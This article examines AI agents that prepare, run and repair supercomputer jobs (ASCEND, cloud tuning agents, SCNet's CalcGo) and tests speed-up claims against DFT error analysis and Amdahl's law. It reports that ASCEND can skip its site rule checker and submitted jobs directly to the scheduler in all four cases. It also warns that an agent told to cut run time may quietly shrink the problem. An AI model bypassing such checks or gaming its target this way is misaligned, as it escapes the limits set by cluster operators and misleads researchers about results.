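A scheduler such as Slurm decides when to run a job based on the size of the request, the user's priority and the state of the machine. This information doesn't show whether the job simulates a whole car or half of one, or whether it repeats a calculation from last week. If the solution diverges in the first ten minutes, some packages will keep computing meaningless numbers until the last step, and the scheduler will record the job as completed normally.

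An agent also has the research request. It can read the log while the job runs, notice that the drag force has reached an absurd value, and cancel the job, saving about 620 of the 640 core-hours. It can run a coarse mesh first and skip the fine one if the designer only needs to know which of two bumpers is clearly better. It can also withdraw queued jobs that an earlier result has made pointless.

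But an agent that works for one user has no basis for deciding whether that user's car simulation matters more than someone else's weather forecast, so the scheduler still has to divide the machine among users. Sochat and Milroy similarly write that agents may not yet be able to act as schedulers on their own, but can improve the resource requests for a particular application.

### ASCEND, an agent that repairs failed jobs

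ASCEND is one of the better-documented agents for this stage of the work. In their demonstrations, Liu and Petersen of North Carolina State University and Herath of Duke ran the agent on the researcher's own laptop. The language model runs on its maker's servers and proposes commands, which programs on the laptop carry out. The researcher can choose Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, but all the published cases used Claude Code.

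The researcher logs in to the cluster once, with a password and a second factor, and the laptop keeps that connection open for up to eight hours. Otherwise, every command would need a fresh login and the agent couldn't work unattended. The agent uses skills, written for each site and reviewed by a person, that describe how to load software there and which failures to expect. The hpcrun tool prepares jobs and checks them against the site's rules, and hpcrepro diagnoses failures.

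The researchers demonstrated repair most clearly by planting a fault. They wrote a test program for two GPUs that ran correctly for 150 seconds and then failed because part of its data was in the wrong processor's memory. The job stopped 2 minutes and 47 seconds after it started. The agent read the log and changed one line, and the corrected job was running 29 seconds after the failure. In an earlier trial, the submission script had an unplanned fault, so the agent needed two rounds of repair, and 78 seconds passed between the last failure and the successful run. These times depend on the cluster having free GPUs. On a busy machine, waiting in the queue again could take far longer than the diagnosis.

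The other cases are closer to research. The agent rebuilt the method behind a published test of a weather-forecasting model and came close to the published error curves. The average deviation was 2.1 per cent for one variable and 2.4 per cent for another, and individual points were off by up to 5 per cent. The original paper didn't say whether its author had smoothed the observations as well as the forecasts, so the agent tried three versions and kept the one that best matched the published graph. Liu and colleagues point out that the match therefore can't confirm that the choice was right.

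The agent also modified r.avaflow, a 12,693-line program that simulates landslides and similar flows, to run on many cores at once. This cut the time for one run from about twelve hours to about two. The researchers required the new version's output to match the old one's bit for bit. When the outputs differed, the agent traced the difference to two errors in the original program, one of which erased cells at the front of the flow. After two simulated minutes, the faulty version had 13 per cent fewer wet cells, and after thirty its flow height was wrong by up to 33 metres. The program had never crashed or printed a warning, so an agent that only responded to error messages would have missed the error.

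Liu and colleagues supervised all of this work and did not keep transcripts of the agent's sessions. Outsiders can check the code, logs and results, but they can't tell how much of the diagnosis came from the agent and how much from the people watching it.

The only failure rates reported for ASCEND are for hpcrun's rule checker. The team gave the checker 30 requests that broke a rule. It rejected 29 and left a person to approve the other, which asked for 10 node-hours when the limit was 8. It also refused 3 of 14 legitimate requests, because it searches for forbidden words and can't tell a command from a comment warning against that command. The agent can skip the checker and submit jobs directly to the scheduler, as it did in all four cases.

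In a small comparison, ASCEND and an ordinary coding agent with the same site documentation each wrote correct job submissions in 10 out of 10 attempts. The ordinary agent needed fewer turns. The team's first scoring program had given the ordinary agent 6 out of 10 because it marked down shell scripts for their format, an error the team later corrected.

The team also designed 16 tasks to measure how well the agent recovers from failures, but hasn't run the full set because an unrestricted agent might damage a cluster that other people are using. The team therefore hasn't measured how often ASCEND repairs a failed job. ASCEND's design also lets the agent submit a job twice if the connection drops just after the first submission, and the user would pay for both runs.

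### Trial and error in the cloud

Sochat and Milroy, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave agents more of the job. Their agents, which used Google's Gemini, had to build each application from its source code, run it on rented Amazon machines, and find which settings and which of 21 machine types gave the best performance. One agent built the software, another deployed it, and a third tuned it. A separate agent read the error messages after a filter had cut some logs from about 300,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to a few thousand. The agents normally had ten attempts at each step and five minutes for each run.

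The agents tended to request runs that were too large. With AMG, a program that solves large systems of equations, they always began with a problem too big for the machine's memory unless the researchers told them to start small. They then reduced it too slowly to succeed within ten attempts. In a later test, the tuning agent tried grids with edges of 270, 215, 150 and 100 points before 80 worked. The first grid had about 38 times as many points as the last. Halving the edge each time would have produced a workable size on the third run instead of the fifth.

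Building the software was sometimes harder than running it. The agents couldn't build Laghos, a fluid program with several dependencies that are hard to set up, in ten attempts. Once the researchers told them which versions to use and allowed up to 20 attempts, they succeeded every time. The agents did better at tuning when they used their own judgement. On AMG, they scored about 1.6 billion this way, compared with 1.4 billion when a formula gave them hints and 0.08 billion when they had to follow a formula exactly. But the formula was poor, since it required more memory than the machines had, so these scores are weak evidence of how the agents would compare with an expert.

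Some mistakes produced no error. The researchers asked for AMG2023, but the agents built AMG2013 every time, and the results of the two are not comparable. Sochat and Milroy also warn that an agent told only to reduce the running time can do so by running a smaller problem. In the car simulation, that would mean a coarser mesh and a less reliable drag figure. They considered failures most dangerous when the agent had nothing to learn from, such as a run that timed out without a message, because the agent then started guessing.

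The agents could not fix a shortage of machines. The researchers wanted 32 nodes of one type to test how performance grows with size, but got only five over a week.

### What the core node has computed

The Sugon 8000's best-known results come from people who spent a long time adapting their programs to it. On 19 November 2026, a team of ten from Chinese institutions won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific work on supercomputers. They had calculated how electrons behave in the iron-molybdenum cofactor, the part of an enzyme where nitrogen from the air becomes ammonia. The calculation covered 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, according to Zhidongxi.

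News reports in China tied the prize closely to SCNet. Zhao (2026), in *国家超算互联网助两项成果夺冠入围2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, wrote that the project's entire development relied on its core node. Swayne (2026), in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize*, quotes the team's own summary from the award announcement. The summary names two machines, LineShine and China's New-generation Intelligent Super-computer (CNIS). LineShine ranked first in the world in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Zhao (2026), in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, identified CNIS as the Sugon 8000.

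The team's summary gives speeds only for LineShine. The program sustained 1.456 exaflops in double precision, or about 1.5 billion billion calculations a second, on 20,480 of its nodes. A Hefei Evening News report, *中国科大联合团队获超算大奖* (2026), says the calculation took 105 minutes on a Chinese exascale machine but doesn't say which one.

For the Sugon 8000, Zhidongxi gives a figure for weak scaling, a test in which the problem grows in step with the number of cards. The efficiency is

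E = t₁ / t_N

where t₁ is the time on one card and t_N the time on N cards. The program kept 94.9 per cent efficiency on 45,000 cards, so a step that took 100 seconds on one card would take about 105 seconds on a problem 45,000 times as large. Getting there took people. Sugon's engineers worked with the team from an early stage, as it moved from 1,000 cards to 10,000 and then to 100,000.

Yicai's *问鼎戈登·贝尔奖 曙光8000实现超算应用新突破* (2026) explains that the prize-winning team used a neural network to represent the state of the electrons. The network is part of the calculation, like a turbulence model in the car simulation, and doesn't plan research, submit jobs or read logs.

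SCNet presented ten applications in Shenzhen on 18 October, and most of the large runs used between 40,000 and 90,000 cards. The applications include a simulation of the universe with 4 trillion dark-matter particles, a model of the world's oceans at one-kilometre resolution, and the rocket-exhaust simulation from Xi'an. *国之重器！它“大尺度”支撑起十大世界级科研应用* (Zhao, 2026) credits them to universities, institutes and companies, often with help from Sugon. Bu Jingde, a chief engineer at Sugon, told Zhao that joint work on the algorithm and the hardware had expanded the atomic simulation among them from 40 billion atoms to 3.6 trillion.

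None of these reports credits an agent with any part of the prize or the ten applications. Some researchers may have used AI to write code without mentioning it, but that would not make their results evidence for the SCNet agent. Zhao's report on SCNet and the prize mentions the platform's scientific agents, which by then covered nearly 200 research workflows, as a separate achievement. In October, Bu said many researchers wanted to build agents on the cluster, and most of them had data but little knowledge of computing.

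## A worked example: screening catalysts for hydrogen

The most detailed account of an SCNet agent doing research is Zhao's report on CalcGo, which the research-services company Ceshigou (测试狗) developed with the platform. In the test Zhao describes, CalcGo compared iron, cobalt, nickel, copper and manganese as catalysts for making hydrogen. The metals were single atoms held by nitrogen in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Cobalt came out best, with a hydrogen adsorption free energy (ΔG_H*) of +0.169 electronvolts (eV).

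### Why hydrogen should bind neither too strongly nor too weakly

An electrolyser uses an electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. At its negative electrode, hydrogen ions from the water pick up electrons and leave in pairs as gas:

2H⁺ + 2e⁻ → H₂

In theory this reaction needs no extra voltage under standard conditions, but real electrodes need some, called the overpotential, which wastes electricity. Platinum keeps the overpotential low, but it is scarce and expensive. Single-atom catalysts are one possible replacement, because they use very little metal and expose nearly all of it to the reaction. The review *Single-Atom Catalysts for Hydrogen Evolution Reaction* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that their performance also depends on the support and on the atoms around the metal.

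The reaction begins when a hydrogen ion picks up an electron and sticks to the catalyst. Another ion and electron can then join it to form H₂, or two hydrogen atoms on neighbouring sites can combine. A good catalyst binds hydrogen strongly enough for atoms to stick, but weakly enough that they don't stay and block the sites. Chemists call this the Sabatier principle.

ΔG_H* measures how strongly hydrogen binds to the catalyst. At zero, hydrogen is equally stable on the catalyst and in the gas. A negative value means it binds more strongly, and a positive value means it binds more weakly, as on CalcGo's cobalt site. *Role of Dihydride and Dihydrogen Complexes in Hydrogen Evolution Reaction* (Di Liberto, Cipriano and Pacchioni, 2021) explains how the chemist Jens Nørskov and co-workers used ΔG_H* to predict a catalyst's activity. A graph of activity against ΔG_H* peaks near zero and falls on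 both sides, so chemists call it a volcano plot.

### What DFT computes

Given the positions of a set of atoms, a DFT program calculates their total energy from the density of their electrons. One part of that energy, which comes from the way electrons avoid each other, has no known exact formula that a program could use. Researchers choose an approximation, called a functional, and there are many to choose from. For hydrogen binding they need three total energies:

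ΔE_H = E(catalyst with H) − E(catalyst) − ½E(H₂)

The calculation uses the energy of half a hydrogen molecule in place of the energy of a hydrogen ion and an electron. The ion and electron are in equilibrium with hydrogen gas at zero volts on the standard scale, so there is no need to simulate an ion moving through water.

DFT energies describe motionless atoms at absolute zero. The free energy adds two corrections:

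ΔG_H* = ΔE_H + ΔE_ZPE − TΔS

ΔE_ZPE is the change in zero-point energy, the vibration that atoms keep even at absolute zero. T is the temperature and ΔS the change in entropy. Hydrogen loses most of its freedom to move when it leaves the gas and sticks to a surface, so ΔS is negative and the last term raises ΔG_H*. At 298 kelvin, about room temperature, it adds roughly 0.20 eV. The zero-point term adds about 0.04 eV, which gives the usual shortcut:

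ΔG_H* ≈ ΔE_H + 0.24 eV

If CalcGo used the shortcut, its value for ΔE_H was −0.071 eV, a tiny difference between large numbers. In common DFT packages, the total energy of a cell this size is a few hundred electronvolts, so an error of 0.1% in one of the energies would be larger than ΔE_H itself. The method works because most of the error is the same with and without the hydrogen, and cancels.

### From the question to the report

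CalcGo starts by working out what the user wants. Zhao doesn't quote the question, but if it were "Which metal is best?", a specialist would need to settle several things. One is whether the water is acidic or alkaline, because in alkaline water the hydrogen has to come from water molecules, which adds a step that ΔG_H* doesn't describe. Another is whether the metal atoms will stay in place. Dobrota, Skorodumova and colleagues calculated this for twelve metals, including CalcGo's five, in *Surface Pourbaix plots of M@N4-graphene single-atom electrocatalysts* (2021). All five should stay in place at the voltages that produce hydrogen. Cobalt would start to dissolve in strong acid at about +0.8 volts, which could matter if the electrode drifts that high when the current is off.

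Next, the agent builds the structures. CalcGo used a 4×4 cell of graphene with a double vacancy, where two neighbouring carbon atoms are missing. Zhao's article shows a question mark in place of the number of nitrogen atoms, but this kind of site usually has four. Dobrota and colleagues built the same model. They started with 32 carbon atoms, removed two, replaced the four around the hole with nitrogen, and put a metal atom in the middle. This leaves 26 carbon atoms, four nitrogen atoms and one metal atom.

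The program repeats this cell endlessly in the plane of the sheet, so each metal atom has copies of itself about 10 ångströms away (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Dobrota and colleagues considered that far enough. *Conventional versus Unconventional Oxygen Reduction Reaction Intermediates on Single Atom Catalysts* uses a larger 5×5 cell, and *Investigation of the Stability and Hydrogen Evolution Activity of Dual-Atom Catalysts* uses a 6×6 cell. A 6×6 version of CalcGo's model would have 71 atoms instead of 31. The computing time for standard DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so each calculation could take up to twelve times as long.

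A specialist also has to decide whether a flat sheet is the right model. *Edge‐hosted Atomic Co−N4 Sites on Hierarchical Porous Carbon* compares five ways of placing cobalt and four nitrogen atoms in graphene. The four arrangements at or between edges had lower formation energies than the one in the middle of a sheet, so a real sample may contain many sites that CalcGo's model leaves out.

The agent then has to find where the hydrogen binds, which isn't always the metal atom. Dobrota and colleagues tried 13 positions. With manganese, iron and cobalt, hydrogen bound most strongly to the metal, but with nickel the most reactive atoms were the carbons next to the nitrogen. *Nanoscale design of an ethylene tetraaniline–bipyridine-based crystalline covalent organic framework* gives ΔG_H* values from −0.281 to +0.475 eV for a different material, a porous organic framework, depending on the binding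 site. For five metals, testing only the metal atom takes 11 structure calculations (five without hydrogen, five with it, and one for the H₂ molecule), while testing all 13 positions takes 71. CalcGo identifies binding sites automatically, but Zhao doesn't say how many it tried.

CalcGo then prepares the DFT jobs, submits them to the scheduler and monitors them. The specialist's main decision here is which functional to use. Dobrota and colleagues used PBE, with a correction for the weak attraction between atoms that aren't bonded. *Sustainability-Aware Discovery of Dual-Atom Hydrogen Evolution Catalysts* (2026) uses RPBE instead, and adds a Hubbard U term for metals such as cobalt and iron. Standard functionals tend to spread the outer d electrons of these metals too widely, and the U term counteracts this. The specialist also chooses the strength of the U term, which is 3.42 eV for cobalt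 and 3.29 eV for iron in that study. Many of these metal sites also have unpaired electrons, and a calculation can settle into the wrong magnetic state without an error message.

The choice of functional doesn't always matter much. The researchers who used the 6×6 cell also tried RPBE and a corrected version of PBE on similar metals, and got results close to those from plain PBE. But somebody has to check this for each kind of problem. *TritonDFT* (Hu, Talit and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that set up DFT calculations and try to balance accuracy against the amount of computation. The researchers argue that earlier automated tools didn't support that trade-off.

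After the jobs finish, CalcGo checks convergence. A DFT program improves its estimate of the electron density in cycles and stops when the energy hardly changes. It also moves the atoms until the forces on them are close to zero. An agent can read from the output whether both conditions were met. Checking whether the settings were fine enough is harder because it takes extra runs, like repeating a car simulation with smaller cells. One setting, the energy cutoff, limits how much detail the program can represent in the electrons' wave patterns. For this kind of catalyst, for example, *Role of Peripheral Coordination Boron in Electrocatalytic Nitrogen Reduction* uses 400 eV, while Dobrota and colleagues use 600 eV. Zhao mentions "physical convergence" checks but gives no thresholds.

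Differences in set-up can add up. *The binding of atomic hydrogen on graphene* (2022) cites earlier studies that all used PBE but found binding energies of −0.79, −0.84 and −0.98 eV for a single hydrogen atom on plain graphene.

Finally, CalcGo turns the energies into a web-page report with three-dimensional structures, a volcano plot, the metals' d-band centres and a record of where the data came from. That record could be the most useful part, since another chemist could use it to find the settings. The plot may add less than it seems to, because the software has to calculate an untested catalyst's activity from ΔG_H*, so the plot contains the same information as a list of the five values. Early volcano plots could reveal a bad prediction because they showed measured activity.

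The d-band centre, the average energy of the metal's d electrons, predicts binding fairly well on ordinary metal surfaces but much less well on single atoms. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Convolutional Neural Networks and Volcano Plots* that it was the most informative of the simple measures they tested, but its rank correlation with binding energy was only −0.33 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation).

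### Can the calculation separate the five metals?

Small errors in ΔG_H* matter because reaction rates depend on energy exponentially. A simple estimate of the effect is the Boltzmann factor:

factor = exp(δ / k_BT)

Here δ is the difference in energy and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature k_BT is 0.0257 eV, so a difference of 0.1 eV gives exp(3.89), or about 49. A difference of 0.2 eV gives about 2,400.

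Yang and colleagues put the typical error of DFT binding energies at 0.1 to 0.2 eV compared with experiment. If CalcGo's result is off by 0.15 eV, the true value could be as low as 0.02 eV or as high as 0.32 eV. By the simple estimate, the site would work at about half the ideal rate at the low value and about 1/250,000 of it at the high value. For nitrogen compounds, *Assessing Exchange-Correlation Functionals for Heterogeneous Catalysis of Nitrogen Species* reports that binding energies typically vary by 0.05 to 0.30 eV between functionals, and that errors against more accurate calculations can exceed 0.6 eV. These figures are only a rough guide to hydrogen.

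A ranking can still be correct despite errors like these if the gaps between the candidates are big enough. Zhao gives the value for cobalt but not for the other four metals, so the gaps in CalcGo's results are unknown. The best available substitutes are the figures from Dobrota and colleagues for the same cell and metals. They published both a binding energy for hydrogen on each catalyst and the voltage at which hydrogen starts to bind, and either can be converted to ΔG_H*. The binding energies are calculated relative to separate hydrogen atoms, so the conversion adds 2.27 eV, which is half the H₂ bond energy in PBE, and then the usual 0.24 eV. Converting the voltage only requires reversing its sign.

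| Metal | ΔG_H* from the binding energy (eV) | ΔG_H* from the voltage (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Manganese | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| Iron | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Cobalt | +0.21 | +0.61 |
| Nickel | +1.16 | +1.43 |
| Copper | +1.14 | +1.39 |

The two columns agree well for manganese and iron. They differ by about a quarter of an electronvolt for nickel and copper, perhaps partly because the 0.24 eV correction is too small for hydrogen bound to carbon. The cobalt figures are much harder to reconcile, because the zero-point and entropy corrections would have to total about 0.64 eV, more than two and a half times the usual amount. One of the two published numbers may be a misprint, or the calculations may have used different magnetic states. Cobalt ranks slightly ahead of iron by binding energy but well behind it by voltage.

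Di Liberto and colleagues cite another published calculation that supports the lower figure for cobalt. It predicted an overpotential of 130 millivolts for cobalt held by four nitrogen atoms in graphene, which corresponds to a ΔG_H* with a magnitude of 0.13 eV. CalcGo's cobalt value looks plausible because, at 0.169 eV, it lies between this and the 0.21 eV in the table. But the claim that cobalt is the best of the five also depends on the value for iron.

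Suppose that each calculated value has a random error with a standard deviation σ of 0.15 eV. The error in the gap between two metals is then

σ_gap = σ√(2(1 − r))

where r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is zero and σ_gap is 0.21 eV. With a true gap of 0.04 eV between cobalt and iron, as the binding energies suggest, the calculation would put them in the wrong order about 42 per cent of the time. Errors for similar sites usually go in the same direction, which helps. But even with a correlation of 0.8, the order would be wrong about a third of the time. For cobalt and manganese, with a gap of 0.24 eV, the chance of a wrong order falls from 13 per cent with unrelated errors to less than 1 per cent with that correlation. Nickel and copper are so far behind that errors of this size would almost never change their place.

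Zhao's article also omits the run time and the functional. Another chemist would need the functional to repeat the calculation, although CalcGo's own report may record it.

### Comparison with real catalysts

Zhao reports no laboratory test of CalcGo's result, but chemists had already made and tested catalysts of this kind. In the study that predicted 130 millivolts for cobalt, the researchers also made the catalysts. Di Liberto and colleagues give the results, measured at a current of 10 milliamps per square centimetre:

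| Metal | Predicted overpotential (mV) | Measured overpotential (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 130 | 230 |
| Tungsten | 930 | 530 |
| Nickel | 1,620 | 590 |

The calculation ranked the three catalysts correctly, but it was off by about a volt for nickel, which it had predicted to be almost useless. Measured overpotentials also depend on things that ΔG_H* leaves out, such as how much catalyst is on the electrode, so close agreement would be partly luck.

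Di Liberto and colleagues argue that part of the problem is the volcano plot itself. Nørskov's model was meant for metal surfaces and assumes that one bound hydrogen atom is enough to describe the reaction. A single metal atom can hold two. The overpotential then depends on the free energies for adding both:

η = |ΔG₁ + ΔG₂| / 2e

Here η is the overpotential, ΔG₁ and ΔG₂ are the free energies for adding the first and second hydrogen atoms, and e is the charge of an electron. For cobalt atoms on molybdenum disulphide, the team calculated +0.340 eV for the first hydrogen and −0.665 eV for the second. The one-hydrogen model predicts an overpotential of 340 millivolts and the two-hydrogen model predicts 162, while the measured value is 84. For nickel held by four carbon atoms in graphene, the predictions are 464 and 197 millivolts, and the measured value is 70. But for cobalt held by three nitrogen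 atoms, both models came close to the measured 150 to 180 millivolts.

Di Liberto and colleagues found that most of the 55 single-atom catalysts they modeled could hold two hydrogen atoms. Zhao's article gives one value of ΔG_H* for cobalt and doesn't mention a second hydrogen atom, so CalcGo probably used the older model. If so, changing the functional or the cell size wouldn't fix the problem, because the calculation would still leave out the step in which a second hydrogen atom binds.

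Cobalt was a well-known candidate long before CalcGo. In *Molecular metal–Nx centres in porous carbon for electrocatalytic hydrogen evolution*, Liang, Brüller and colleagues (2015) described a carbon catalyst with scattered cobalt–nitrogen sites, which they made and tested in acid. They reported 0.39 reaction cycles per second at each cobalt site with an overpotential of 100 millivolts, and 6.5 with 200. A known answer is useful in a demonstration because a badly wrong result would stand out. But CalcGo's test is therefore evidence only that the agent can complete a standard calculation and reach a reasonable answer, not that it can find a catalyst nobody has thought of. Zhao writes that laboratory trial and error can take months to establish a candidate's basic properties. To save some of that time, a chemist could probably leave out nickel and copper based on calculations like these, but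 would still have to make and test both the cobalt and the iron versions.

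## Testing the claim that a day's work takes an hour

Xinhua reported that the SCNet agent does in roughly an hour what used to take a whole day. The Star wrote that the work "once took scientists a full day", which suggests that people were busy for all of it. But a task can also take a day because a researcher spends an hour setting up a simulation and then leaves it to run overnight. An agent could save very little of that time.

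Neither report defines "a day". If it means 24 hours, finishing in one hour cuts the time by 95.8 per cent and makes the work 24 times as fast. If it means an eight-hour working day, the time falls by 87.5 per cent and the work is eight times as fast. The tasks are also unknown, so SCNet may have timed all of the agent's scenarios or only the one that went best.

The claimed hour may or may not include time spent waiting in the queue. In *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?*, Garénaux and Bodin (2026) analysed one week of jobs from October 2025 and one from March 2026 on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. Many users submitted bursts of identical jobs, and within a burst each job tended to wait longer than the one before. Once they removed the large bursts that showed this pattern most clearly, roughly half of the remaining jobs started within 45 seconds.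 An agent that tests 71 structures for a catalyst study would probably submit such a burst, so it could wait far longer than a single demonstration job would.

Failed runs and human checking also reduce the time saved. If three in ten attempts fail and must be restarted from the beginning, an hour per attempt becomes about 1.4 hours per success. If a researcher then needs an hour to check the report, an eight-fold gain falls to about three-fold. *Research with AI Agents* (2026), a review of how agents affect scientific work, argues that faster output makes it more urgent to decide who will review it.

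### The limit on the speed-up

Elapsed time has three parts:

T = H + Q + C

H is human work, including any time when the job sits idle until someone returns to it. Q is the time in the queue and C the time spent computing. If an agent does the human part a times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

S = (H + Q + C) / (H/a + Q + C) = 1 / (1 − h + h/a)

where h is the human share of the original time, H/T. However large a becomes, S can't exceed 1/(1 − h). Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law.

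If computing takes 20 per cent of the time and there is no queue, the work can be sped up at most fivefold, so an eight-hour task would still take at least 96 minutes. An eight-hour task can be cut to one hour only if queueing and computing together take no more than 12.5 per cent of the original time. For a 24-hour task, the maximum is 4.2 per cent.

The next table gives the overall speed-up for three kinds of task. Developers of other agents have reported the factors of 36 and 480 for setup alone.

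| Human part becomes | Human share 50% | Human share 80% | Human share 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 36 times as fast | 1.9 | 4.5 | 13.1 |
| 480 times as fast | 2.0 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| Instant | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

At a human share of 80 per cent, going from 36 to 480 hardly matters, because almost all the remaining time is computing.

An agent can also raise the limit by making the computing faster. Hu and colleagues had language models choose how to divide DFT calculations among processor cores. The best choices sped up one stage by up to 16.1 per cent over the default, while some weaker models slowed it down. If the whole computing part ran 16.1 per cent faster, the limit in the 20 per cent case would rise from 5 to 5.8. Rewriting a program can speed it up much more. The ASCEND agent cut a landslide simulation from twelve hours to two, but it did so in a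 supervised programming project rather than as part of a routine request.

### How much of the work is manual

You Liang, who heads high-performance computing at Alibaba Cloud, told Leo Zhang that human work still takes more than 80 per cent of the time and computing less than 20 per cent. The human work consists of preparing data, configuring software, arranging tasks and analysing results. Alibaba Cloud sells WorkAgent to automate this work, so he has a commercial reason to prefer a high figure, and Zhang's column includes no measurements to support the estimate.

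Even if the estimate is right, an eight-fold gain needs a computing share well below 20 per cent. Some of the manual time may also be waiting, since the column describes researchers watching the queue, and an agent can't make other users' jobs finish sooner. Faster machines would help. You said that better hardware, networking and storage had saved a Chinese carmaker about 25 per cent of its computing time. That saving would reduce a 20 per cent share to 15 per cent of the original total and raise the limit on the gain to 6.7-fold.

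An older study from outside the cloud business supports part of You's estimate. For *DART System Analysis* (2005), Hardwick, Clay and colleagues asked 23 engineering analysts at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States how long they spent on each of ten steps, from editing the geometry to archiving the results. Preparing the geometry and mesh took about 73 per cent of the analysts' time, after the team weighted the answers by the laboratory's workload. Submitting and monitoring simulations took about 4 per cent. The study shows that setup can take most of the human effort, but it can't confirm the 80/20 split because the team left queueing and computing time out of the analysts' hours. The analysts also estimated from memory, and their answers varied widely.

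The Sandia analysts also repeated much of their work. On average, they worked on the mesh about twelve times and ran the simulation six or seven times, not counting later studies of different designs. An agent that made fewer mistakes could save much of the time spent on this repetition without doing any step faster. The only fluid-flow example took an estimated 253 hours of human work, more than six working weeks, so a simulation that a person can finish in a day is fairly simple by comparison.

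A survey report by the industry research firm Tech-Clarity (2016), hosted by the simulation-software company Siemens, gave a lower figure of 38 per cent of simulation time for preparation, though it may have divided the work differently. An agent that removed only preparation could make the work at most 1.6 times as fast.

### A task that is mostly setup

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) provides the best example of a setup-heavy task. It equips a coding agent to write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates rock and fluids underground. The agent took about five minutes to write the two files needed for one test problem, in which carbon dioxide pushes salt water through rock.

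Two geoscientists who were new to GEOS tried the same problem in a one-hour session, and each finished only the first file. One of them later tried again without a time limit and completed both files in about three hours, with a quality score close to the agent's. The 36-fold figure comes from this second attempt. A GEOS developer estimated that an experienced user would need less than 30 minutes, so the speedup for such a user would be at most six-fold.

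The researchers scored the files by their similarity to a correct set and didn't time a simulation. To see what the gain would mean for elapsed time, suppose that the job waits ten minutes in the queue, runs for ten, and needs 20 minutes of checking:

| Minutes | Newcomer | Experienced user | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the files | 180 | 30 | 5 |
| Queue | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Computing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
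| Checking the result | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 220 | 70 | 45 |

The agent is now about five times as fast as the newcomer and 1.6 times as fast as the experienced user. A longer setup would bring the result closer to SCNet's claim. If the newcomer needed seven hours to write the files and the agent still wrote them 36 times as fast, the total would fall from 7 hours 40 minutes to about 52 minutes.

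It's uncertain whether the agent would keep that advantage on harder problems. The GEOS developer said that an experienced user takes "a couple of days" to write files for simulations combining several kinds of physics, so the agent could save a lot of time. But on a set of harder problems, files from the best version of the agent averaged only 0.79 out of 1 for similarity to the correct files, and a person would have to find and fix the differences.

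### A task that is mostly computing

A transition state is the highest-energy arrangement that atoms pass through during a reaction, and its energy largely determines how fast the reaction goes. In *TSAgent*, Madhavan, Sweeney and colleagues (2026) compared an agent at finding transition states with three PhD students who had three to five years' experience of such searches. They all worked on the same ten reactions with the same DFT settings. The students succeeded 73 per cent of the time on average and the agent 70 per cent.

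Each successful search took the students an average of 47 minutes of work and about 6,700 core-hours of computing. The agent used about 9,800 core-hours because it needed more attempts to find an approach that worked. Madhavan and colleagues didn't publish elapsed times, but assuming 512 cores, the students' calculations would take roughly 13.1 hours and the agent's 19.2. Even with the 47 minutes added, the students would finish more than five hours earlier. The agent would match their total time only with about 4,000 cores, where its extra 3,100 core-hours would take about 47 minutes. A calculation of this size probably couldn't use that many cores efficiently.

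This comparison leaves out the agent's ability to restart failed jobs at any hour. If a job fails at two in the morning, the agent can restart it immediately, but a student would have to come in first. Restarts are common in this work. In a larger test with 100 reactions, the agent found 40 per cent of the transition states without revising its plan and 83 per cent with up to five revisions. If a student works eight hours a day, a job that fails at a random time on a weekday would sit idle for a little over five hours on average. Two such delays would bring the students' total to almost 25 hours and make the agent about 1.3 times as fast as the students.

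The car simulation has the same problem. Even on 512 cores it runs for two hours, however quickly the agent prepares it.

SCNet's claim is plausible for short calculations that a newcomer would spend most of a day setting up. Many of the platform's intended users are newcomers, so such cases could be common. The claim is much less plausible for experienced users with well-tested scripts, and it can't be true of a simulation that takes several hours to run unless the agent finds a faster way to run it.

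### Timings from comparable agents

A long list of similar claims appeared the day after SCNet's launch. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bohrium + SciMaster*, describe a Chinese research platform called Bohrium, the SciMaster software that coordinates agents on it, and eleven agents for different fields. They report that the agents cut the time from start to finish by orders of magnitude. These are some of their comparisons:

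| Task | Stated time without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | 2–3 hours | About 3 minutes |
| Checking a molecule against existing patents | About 2 days | About 10 minutes |
| Turning written equations into a simulation | Several days | Under 1 hour |
| Analysing data from a particle-physics simulation | About a month | About 1 day |
| Drafting a survey of a field | At least a month for one or two researchers | About 4 hours |

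The baselines look like round estimates, and the length of a day is unclear here too. Going from two days to ten minutes is a 288-fold speedup if a day means 24 hours, but 96-fold if it means an eight-hour workday. The survey comparison also sets a month of human work against a draft that someone still has to check.

As the speed-up formula predicts, the largest gains with clear numbers are for reading and writing, which need little heavy computing. The equation-solving agent comes closest to SCNet's claim, but it was a prototype, as were five of the other ten agents. The comparison gives no times for four agents. Unfortunately, one of these is FlowXMaster, a fluid-flow agent that does almost exactly what Jiang promised for the car. It can build a three-dimensional model from a single picture of a car and simulate the air around it. Zhang and colleagues also have an interest in the results,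 because several of them work at DP Technology, the company behind Bohrium, and Bohrium charges for some services.

Other developers have also used estimated baselines. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports that an agent set up simulations a median of 480 times as fast as experts, but the experts reported their own times and the comparison excludes computing time. *Research and Prototyping Study of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Electromagnetic Simulations* (2025) compares a few seconds of AI work with the eight, four or two hours that an engineer "might need", depending on seniority. Hu and colleagues surveyed DFT users with PhD-level training, who estimated that they complete less than one setup an hour.

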